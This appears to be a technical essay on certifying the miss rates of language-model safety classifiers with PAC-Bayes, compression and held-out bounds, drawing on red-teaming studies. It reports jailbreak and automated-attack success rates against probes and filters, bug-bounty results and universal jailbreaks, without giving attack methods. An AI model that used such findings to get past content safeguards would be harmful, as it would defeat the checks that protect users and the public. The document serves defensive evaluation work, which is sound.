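However, the certificate applies to the average over Q, and developers normally deploy one fixed network. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) calls this mismatch one of the main problems with applying PAC-Bayes theory to neural networks. If Q puts all its probability on one network, the divergence is ln(1/P), where P is that network's prior probability. If the prior is spread over real-valued weights, any single setting has probability zero and the bound is vacuous. A network with a finite description avoids this problem.

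### Compression bounds

Suppose a fixed decoder can rebuild the trained network from a description of L bits. The prior gives that network probability 2^(−L). These probabilities add up to at most 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another. If the network makes no errors on n examples, the certified error is

ε = 1 − exp(−(L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n).

The plain stored-bits count includes every bit that a network's format allows. Here the developer measures L after training, so a network that compresses well gets a tighter certificate.

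An adapter for a language model might be compressed to 50,000 bits and make no errors on 100,000 harmful training examples. The description contributes 50,000 × 0.693 = 34,657 and the confidence level adds 3. Dividing the total by 100,000 gives an exponent of 0.347. Using the exponent itself as the bound, as the earlier stored-bits calculations do, gives about 35%, while the exact formula gives 29%. The adapter is already about 670 times smaller than the rank-8 adapter with 2.1 million 16-bit weights, but a 1% certificate would require compressing it to about 1,400 bits.

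Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first compression bounds for language models by combining low-rank adapters with training in a random subspace. These bounds cover next-token prediction by models with over 800 million weights. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, noted that the earlier bounds had worked only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. They counted tokens instead of whole documents as data points, which gave them a much larger sample and non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. However, an error rate for next-token prediction is not a miss rate, and a classifier usually gives one verdict per exchange, so counting tokens would not enlarge its sample.

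### Safety classifiers with 80-bit adapters

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied compression bounds to safety classifiers. They fine-tuned two Llama Guard 3 and three Qwen3Guard models, each with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on four public data sets.

Their most compact adapter, LoRA-GT, can train as little as one number per layer. A random seed fixes the directions in which the layer's weight matrices can move, and the trained number sets how far they move. Rounding that number to two bits allows only a step forward, a step back or no step. The 32 layers of Llama Guard 3 8B then need 64 bits, and one shared 16-bit step size brings the total to 80, apart from small extras such as the seed. The frozen model adds nothing to this total.

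The table shows total error rates for Qwen3Guard 8B. The held-out column gives the Clopper–Pearson bound computed from the compressed adapter's errors on the test set.

| Data set | Training examples | Test examples | Compressed adapter, test error | Certified from training data | Certified from test data | Ordinary adapter, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 196 | 15.8% | 36.0% | 20.7% | 9.7% |
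| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 336 | 14.3% | 26.5% | 17.8% | 10.7% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 1,925 | 15.1% | 17.8% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 33,396 | 16.2% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 14.1% |

On BeaverTails, the certificate computed from training data is within a percentage point of the measured error. The certificates for ordinary low-rank adapters, which have descriptions of 0.8 to 28 million bits, were all vacuous. Across all five models, the adapter's description length predicted the certificate better than the underlying model's size did.

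Compressing adapters to obtain certificates raised their error rates on BeaverTails to 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points above those of ordinary adapters. A held-out bound can certify an error rate of at most 14.6% for the ordinary Qwen3Guard 8B adapter, even after a correction for the six configurations from which Lamb and colleagues selected it. This limit is below the compressed adapter's measured error. A developer who compresses an adapter only to obtain a certificate may therefore deploy a worse classifier.

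Lamb and colleagues certify total error, but the same formula applies to harmful examples alone. If an 80-bit adapter caught every harmful example, about 7,000 of them would be enough to certify a miss rate below 1%. This is well within the usability test's limit, even for a classifier with 8 billion weights. The obstacle is the classifier's accuracy, since the compressed adapters in the study had total test error rates of 13% to 28%. Held-out testing would give the same guarantee with only 299 harmful examples, or about 4% of those 7,000.

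Lamb and colleagues argue that training on all the data matters most when labels are scarce. They also value the bound as an explanation, because a held-out test does not show which features of an adapter help it work on new data. The certificate requires that the underlying model did not depend on the labelled sample, and they say they know of no evidence that the models were trained on these data sets.

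### Prompts and reasoning models

A more informative prior can shorten the description of a prompt. The count in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* uses 17 bits per token, as if all sequences were equally likely. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that such uninformative priors can give vacuous bounds when data are scarce, and uses priors that favour some prompts over others. For example, if a language model fixed in advance assigns a 500-token policy an average of 3 bits per token, the description shrinks from 8,500 bits to 1,500. Certifying a 1% miss rate then takes about 104,000 harmful examples instead of 590,000, if the prompt misses none of them.

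Some classifiers write out reasoning before their verdict and choose each token partly at random, so one input can get different verdicts. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, handle this by treating the random numbers as part of the input. Given those numbers, the model's output is fixed and the compression argument applies. For yes-or-no scores, their lower limit on accuracy is the observed accuracy minus

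(1 + 1/√r)·√((L·ln 2 + 2·ln L + ln(2/δ))/(2n)),

where r is the number of answers sampled for each of the n prompts.

The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the final network, so developers can use a much larger network to find it. Zhu and colleagues first train an ordinary adapter by reinforcement learning, then train a tiny adapter to imitate it. The tiny adapters kept 84–97% of the ordinary ones' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the certified accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. None of these tasks was safety classification, but developers could use the same method to compress a safety classifier.

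### The polytope safety classifier

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) also pairs a learned safety classifier with a sample bound. Its method, SaP, describes safe activations as a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces called facets. An encoder turns the language model's activations into 16,384 features, and each facet is a linear test on those features. The classifier flags an input that fails any test. The system can also steer the activations back inside the polytope while the model generates text.

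The bound combines a dimension D for polytopes with t facets and margin γ, which Chen and colleagues give as order t·log t/γ², with a general theorem from Anthony and Bartlett's textbook. The theorem's sample size is

n = (256/ε²)·(18·D·ln²(128/ε) + ln(16/δ)).

For a polytope with 50 facets, a margin of 1 and the unstated constant in D set to 1, D is about 196. Even ε = 100%, which guarantees nothing, then requires 21 million examples, and ε = 1% requires about 800 billion. A margin of 1 is the largest that can separate two classes in a ball of radius 1. The formula depends on the margin but not on the number of features.

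Much of this looseness comes from using a theorem that allows training errors, even though Chen and colleagues assume that the polytope separates the data perfectly. Gottlieb and colleagues give a VC bound with explicit constants, 2t·(2/γ + 1)²·log₂(3t) for t facets and margin γ, which is about 6,500 for 50 facets and a margin of 1. Combined with the error bound for classifiers that make no training errors, it certifies an error rate of at most 35% from 300,000 examples, roughly the size of the BeaverTails training set. With a margin of 0.1, the VC bound rises to about 319,000 and the certificate is vacuous.

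SaP's measured error on BeaverTails was 17.8% with activations from Llama2-7B or Ministral-8B and 19.7% with those from Qwen2-1.5B. The favourable calculation is within a factor of about two of these errors, but its assumptions do not describe the trained system. It treats the encoder as fixed, although training adjusts it too. For Llama2-7B, the encoder has about 67 million weights, compared with 819,250 for a 50-facet polytope, so the calculation leaves out almost 99% of the trained weights. Finding a polytope that fits is also hard in the worst case. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) cites proofs that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always learn even an intersection of two half-spaces if its output must also be an intersection of two half-spaces. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to verify and present the theory as a starting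 point.

A certificate for classification error would also not have covered how well steering works. In tests on attack data for Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural network classified 97.3% of examples correctly and SaP 91.2%. An automated attack called GCG succeeded 27.1% of the time when the ordinary network steered the model and 0.4% of the time when SaP did.

### Limits on data-dependent bounds

A bound that is tight on one data set may be loose on another. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar and colleagues (2023) call a bound uniformly tight if it stays close to the true error for every training algorithm and every distribution. They prove that no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network is uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting, where networks have far more capacity than the data can constrain.

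The tanh probe, which can shatter a set of 262,144 inputs, illustrates the problem. Suppose each of these inputs gets a random label and a tenth of them are used for training. One algorithm returns a network that labels every input correctly. Another returns a network that matches the training labels but labels the remaining inputs at random, so its error rate is about 45%. The first algorithm would need luck or outside knowledge, but the theorem covers all algorithms. With either algorithm, the network matches the training labels and is equally likely to produce any labelling of the remaining inputs, so it is impossible to tell from the training set and network which algorithm was used. A bound high enough for the second algorithm is therefore about 45 percentage points too high for the first.

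Knowing the algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm learns certain distributions well, no bound can be uniformly tight for it in the overparameterised setting, even one that takes the algorithm into account. They cite experiments by Jiang and colleagues (2020), who examined more than a dozen bounds and found none uniformly tight. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) adds that many of the complexity measures in that study ranked networks in the wrong order, giving higher complexity to networks with lower test error.

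These results do not invalidate the certificates above, because a valid bound may be loose in some cases and tight in others. A developer needs it to be tight only for one classifier on one distribution. Compression bounds can achieve this by restricting the classifier so that it is no longer overparameterised. For example, an 80-bit adapter has far too few possible settings to fit 300,000 arbitrary labels. The compression bound was vacuous for the ordinary adapters in the same study, which had up to 28 million bits.

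The theorem also does not apply to certificates that use held-out examples, because those examples add information that the training set and the network do not contain. In the tanh example, the network with a 45% error rate would classify all ten fresh examples correctly only about once in 400 attempts.

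## Whether red-team data satisfy the assumptions

The certificates discussed so far hold only if the harmful examples are drawn independently from the harmful inputs that the classifier meets in use. Red-team data rarely meet this condition. A few people or programs write most of the examples, often by varying one idea many times, and another program often supplies the labels. Real attackers may raise other topics, write much longer inputs, and change their methods once they see what the classifier blocks. Some of these problems only increase the number of examples needed, but others leave no fixed distribution to which a certificate could apply.

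### Attempts that come in families

Suppose red-teamers send 10,000 harmful prompts in 50 families of 200, where each family contains variations on one attack. A classifier that misses one prompt is then more likely to miss others in the same family. If the outcomes of any two prompts in a family have correlation ρ, and each family has m prompts, the variance of the observed miss rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With ρ = 0.1,

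1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and 10,000/20.9 ≈ 480.

The 10,000 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 480 independent ones. If the classifier catches them all, the Clopper–Pearson bound for 480 examples puts the miss rate below 0.62%. Treating all 10,000 as independent would give a bound of 0.03%.

Adding prompts to the same 50 families hardly helps, because with a within-family correlation of 0.1 the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.1 = 500. With 100,000 prompts from these families, it would be 498. Spreading the original 10,000 prompts over 1,000 families of ten would raise it to about 5,300.

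These figures depend on knowing the correlation. A developer who does not want to assume a value can test only one randomly chosen prompt from each family. If the families are independent draws, this gives 50 independent examples, and catching all of them certifies a miss rate below 5.8%. Certifying a miss rate below 1% would take 299 families.

Dependence between chunks greatly reduces the effective sample size in real data. Reflection AI's cyber-misuse probe caught 93.1% of the 25,004 harmful chunks in the main test, and Alfano and colleagues give a standard error of 0.5 percentage points after allowing for related conversations. About 2,600 independent chunks would give the same standard error (0.931 × 0.069/0.005²), a tenth of the actual number. At a stricter threshold, where the probe caught 65.0% with a standard error of 1.8 points, the effective sample size was about 700.

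The probe's measured miss rate also depends on whether one counts attacks or behaviours. An automated red-teaming agent from the company Gray Swan had made 15,507 attacks on the language model that the probe monitors, covering 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and 1,282 had succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, and the probe failed to flag 87 of them, or 6.8%. Those 87 covered 16 of the 77 behaviours that the agent had elicited, or 21%. The second rate matters more if an attacker needs only one success per behaviour.

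Test examples can also depend on the training data. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 2,147 long attack prompts from shorter requests and found that 1,711 matched requests in the training set. They excluded these from the test, which left 436 prompts.

### Wrong labels

A certificate measures errors against the labels, so wrong labels can distort it in either direction. If 2% of the examples labelled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect classifier passes them and appears to have a 2% miss rate. The developer then cannot certify a miss rate below 1%, but this kind of labelling error does not make an unsafe classifier look safe.

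Harmful inputs that the labeller mistakes for harmless ones are more dangerous, because they never enter the harmful test set. Suppose the labeller overlooks 2% of harmful inputs and the classifier misses them too. If a certificate bounds the miss rate on the other 98% at 1%, it guarantees only that the true miss rate is below about 3%.

Shared mistakes of this kind are likely when one program labels both the training and the test data. Reflection AI used the same language-model workflow for both, so its probe could learn the workflow's mistakes, and the test would score them as correct. Alfano and colleagues found signs of labelling errors. The probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in conversations that also contained harm, but only 0.80% of chunks in entirely harmless conversations. When the team read the flagged chunks from the first group, many appeared to be harmful. The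 team did not correct the labels or the published rates. It also did not inspect chunks that both the workflow and the probe had passed, where shared mistakes would be.

Experts would have to read a very large amount of live traffic to find harm that the labeller overlooked. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful and the labeller overlooks 2% of those, experts would find about one overlooked case for every 500,000 inputs they read.

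### New topics and longer inputs

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made every test set differ from the training data. They trained their main probes on 3,175 examples after subsampling, including 1,928 short attack prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. The training data contained no long inputs, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) or attacks from automated red teaming. The table gives error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a classifier. The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, and the selected probe is the design the team chose for further experiments.

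| Test data | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miss rate** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **False alarm rate** | | | | |
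| Short ordinary traffic | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary traffic | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless cybersecurity conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

A certificate from the short attacks would put the linear probe's miss rate below about 16%. That bound would hold for short attacks, but the probe missed almost every long one. Adding long inputs to an attention probe's training data cut its miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources. The selected probe missed only 3.0% of long attacks without any long training data because it scores short stretches of text separately.

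A single average can hide differences in error between kinds of data. Kramár and colleagues report a weighted test error of 2.6% for the selected probe, although it misses 42.5% of the attacks from automated red teaming. The weighted error is low because their weights emphasise false alarms on ordinary traffic. They note that many of their results have large error bars and suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors.

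The shifts were smaller for the Reflection AI probe, but it also did worse on unfamiliar data. At one fixed threshold, it missed 2.2% of harmful conversations from the company's own red-teaming campaign, 7.5% of those from real use, and 10.2% of those from Gray Swan. It missed 21.3% of harmful single requests from CyberSecEval, a public test set, compared with 5.3% of the harmful requests in the main test.

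Alfano and colleagues also varied the source of the training data. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained only on the red-teaming campaign scored 0.937 on new conversations from that campaign but 0.698 on conversations from real use and outside vendors. Training on a mixture raised the second score to 0.836 and lowered the first only to 0.930. Training on simulated tools instead of real ones had little effect, lowering the score on conversations with real tools from 0.903 to 0.892.

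If only the proportions of known attack types change, a separate certificate for each type is enough. The miss rate on any mixture is a weighted average of the miss rates on its parts, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. For five attack types, a developer can test each with δ = 1%, which takes 459 examples per type if the classifier misses none. With 95% confidence, the miss rate is then below 1% for every mixture of the five. This guarantee does not cover a sixth type, and DeepMind's selected probe missed more than 1% of the attacks in each of the five types in the table.

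### What theory offers for shifted data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask when a classifier trained on one distribution, the source, will do well on another, the target. For every classifier in a class H, they prove that

target error ≤ source error + ½·d(source, target) + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the two distributions differ, using pairs of classifiers in H. It is twice the largest difference, over all such pairs, between how often the two classifiers disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The constant λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in H achieves. It is large if classifying the two distributions accurately requires incompatible rules, and a developer cannot calculate it without target labels.

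For the miss rate, λ is zero if H contains a classifier that flags everything, since that classifier misses nothing on either distribution. It disagrees with any other classifier exactly on the inputs that the other one misses, so ½·d must be at least as large as the biggest change in miss rate for any classifier in H. The miss rate of DeepMind's linear probe was 85 percentage points higher on the long attacks than on the short ones, so the theorem could not have given a useful bound for that shift.

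Estimating the divergence brings the VC dimension back. With m inputs from each distribution and a class of VC dimension d_VC, the theorem adds a sampling term of

4·√((2·d_VC·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m).

This term alone is 138 percentage points for the linear probe's 4,097 weights and a million inputs from each distribution. Reducing it to one point would take about 33 billion inputs from each. These inputs need no labels if the theorem is used to bound total error, which makes it useful when labels are scarce but text is plentiful. To bound the miss rate, however, they must all be harmful, including those from real use. A developer who had even a few hundred harmful inputs from real use could test the classifier on them directly.

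Ben-David and colleagues also study training on many source examples and a few target examples. Mixing them can give a better classifier, as it did for Reflection AI, but a held-out certificate for the target still needs target examples.

### Do guarantees end at the training distribution?

Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that classical bounds guarantee a classifier's accuracy only on its training distribution, so the classifier needs retraining to keep its guarantee if the distribution changes. The paper is about gates used to approve or reject an AI system's changes to its own weights, but this argument would apply equally to content filters.

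A VC bound computed from training data limits the classifier's error only on the distribution that produced the data. The classifier can have any error rate on a different distribution. For example, the classifier that caught most short attacks missed 99.1% of long ones.

The argument is overstated for held-out bounds, because the test examples determine which distribution the certificate covers. A developer can train on short prompts, test on long ones, and get a valid certificate for long prompts without retraining. Separate certificates for each known type of prompt can also cover every mixture of those types. A classifier without a guarantee may still work, as DeepMind's selected probe did on long attacks.

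Scrivens proposes replacing the classifier with a verifier, which accepts a modification only if it can prove it safe. Scrivens acknowledges that this guarantee also holds only under defined conditions, but within them it has no statistical error. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, the verifier accepted only weights close enough to a known safe setting, and all 50 sampled modifications in that region were safe. However, "safe" meant that the model's score for predicting text stayed within a set limit, and the guarantee relied on an estimated constant. No comparable formula defines harmful text, so a content filter has nothing similar to verify.

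The paper's main impossibility theorem implies that when safe and unsafe cases overlap enough, a classifier that never accepts an unsafe case must reject nearly every safe one. This does not settle the matter for filters either, because the theorem assumes continuous inputs, while text is discrete, and it allows a classifier whose errors are rare but not zero. Its core version also assumes that the distributions stay the same over time, so it does not describe attackers who adapt.

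### Attackers who adapt

A certificate assumes that the distribution of harmful inputs is fixed before the test. An attacker who can see what the classifier blocks chooses the next input accordingly, so the distribution depends on the classifier. Even if the certified miss rate is 1%, an attacker who finds one input that gets through can keep sending it, and the miss rate for that attacker is then 100%.

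Success also depends on an attacker's effort and skill. Alfano and colleagues ran two automated attackers against Beam, the language model that their probe monitors, with its defences held fixed. Given 256 queries for each of 100 harmful objectives, one attacker achieved 84% of them and the other 54%. The better attacker had reached 50% after 30 queries. In the Gray Swan replay, the agent had attacked Beam without feedback from the probe, so the low rate of unflagged attacks does not measure how often an attacker who could see the probe's decisions would evade it. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

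Anthropic tests its classifiers by paying people to break them. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. Red-teamers tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counts as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it gets answers at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

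| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

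Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a strategy that worked for all eight questions.

The vulnerability figures are discovery rates, not miss rates. The numerator counts successful strategies. Each strategy may involve many missed inputs, and a missed input that did not lead to a high-risk strategy is not counted. The denominator includes all queries, harmful or not, from participants whose refusal rate was above 5%. The queries are also not independent, because participants learn from each refusal.

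Treating one vulnerability in 198,000 queries as one miss in 198,000 independent examples would give a Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.0024%. In a separate test on recorded red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that about 1.4% of attacks got past their best linear probe when it was used alone. This is much closer to a measurement of a miss rate, although it comes from a fixed collection of attacks and a different classifier.

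The numbers are weak evidence for ranking the systems, even when treated as discovery rates. If the first and final systems were equally hard to break and discoveries were independent, a split of the 14 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the conditions before testing the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the maximum reward to $35,000.

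The result also depends on who attacks. No participant in the bounty programme found a strategy that worked for all eight questions against the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated method that produces such universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

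In principle, a developer could certify resistance to adaptive attacks by treating each attacker as one example. The developer would draw 299 attackers independently from the relevant population and give each full feedback and a fixed time limit. If none succeeded, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attackers would succeed within that limit. The 1,736 hours would have given each of 299 people less than six hours. Giving each person 30 hours would take almost 9,000 hours, and the certificate would still cover only attackers like those recruited.

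False alarm rates are easier to certify because ordinary users have no reason to search for harmless inputs that trigger the filter, and live traffic comes from the distribution the filter faces in use. Since harmful inputs are rare, the share of all traffic that a filter flags is roughly an upper limit on its false alarm rate, even if nobody labels the flagged inputs. Anthropic's figures of 0.036% to 0.073% therefore fit the assumptions much better than its vulnerability counts do, although traffic can change from month to month.

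### Learning against an adversary

Learning theory models attackers who change inputs in response to the classifier. Each input x has a perturbation set U(x) containing every version of x that the attacker may send instead. The classifier makes a robust error on x if it mislabels any of those versions. The original inputs are still independent draws, so the robust error rate is well defined.

In this model, a small VC dimension no longer guarantees that ordinary training produces a robust classifier. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) constructs a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner, meaning one that must return a classifier from the class, can learn robustly, however many examples it has.

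The construction uses blocks of 3m inputs, each input with its own separate perturbation set. Every classifier for a block labels all the original inputs correctly but mislabels one perturbed version of each of m inputs, its weak points. Each classifier has a different set of weak points, and no two mislabel the same perturbed version, which keeps the VC dimension small. Suppose the true distribution covers 2m inputs, none of which are weak points for some classifier. A learner that has seen m of these cannot tell which m of the remaining 2m inputs the distribution covers, so on average about half of the covered inputs it has not seen will be weak points of the classifier it chooses. Its average robust error is therefore at least 25%, and larger blocks give the same bound for larger samples.

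The same work proves that any class with finite VC dimension can be learned robustly, for every choice of perturbation sets, if the learner may return a classifier from outside the class. But *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) points out that this method sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. The linear probe has a VC dimension of 4,097, so a guarantee that required exponentially many examples would have no practical value for it.

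Certifying a finished classifier is simpler than learning one. If a developer could check every version in U(x) for each held-out example, each example would either pass or fail, and 299 passes with no failures would certify a robust miss rate below 1%. For text, U(x) is hard to define and check because it would have to contain every rewording, translation or longer conversation with the same harmful purpose, and nobody can list them all. Testing some of them with an automated attacker gives only a lower estimate of the robust miss rate, because a stronger attacker might succeed where that one failed.

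### Evidence that official guidance accepts

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The requirements can come from a company's own safety framework or usage policy. For example, a rule against using a model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. AISI also recommends that developers name the attackers they considered and any assumptions they made.

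The evidence AISI accepts includes red-teaming of the whole system or its parts, tests on existing data sets, and automated robustness tests. AISI wants third parties to collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected. The list is open-ended, so a held-out certificate could count as a test on existing data, but the guidance sets no numerical error rate and does not require a certificate.

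In May 2025, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gave an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A miss-rate certificate could support a claim in a safety case about a specified population, such as single cyber-misuse requests of five tested types. The developer would need other evidence that real attackers stay within that population, or that the system remains safe when they do not.

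In Anthropic's published lessons from deployment, Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming alongside automated tests, because developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases. They also found that software bugs can let attacks through even when the classifier works, so they recommend testing the complete system. A certificate computed from the classifier's verdicts alone would not reflect such bugs.
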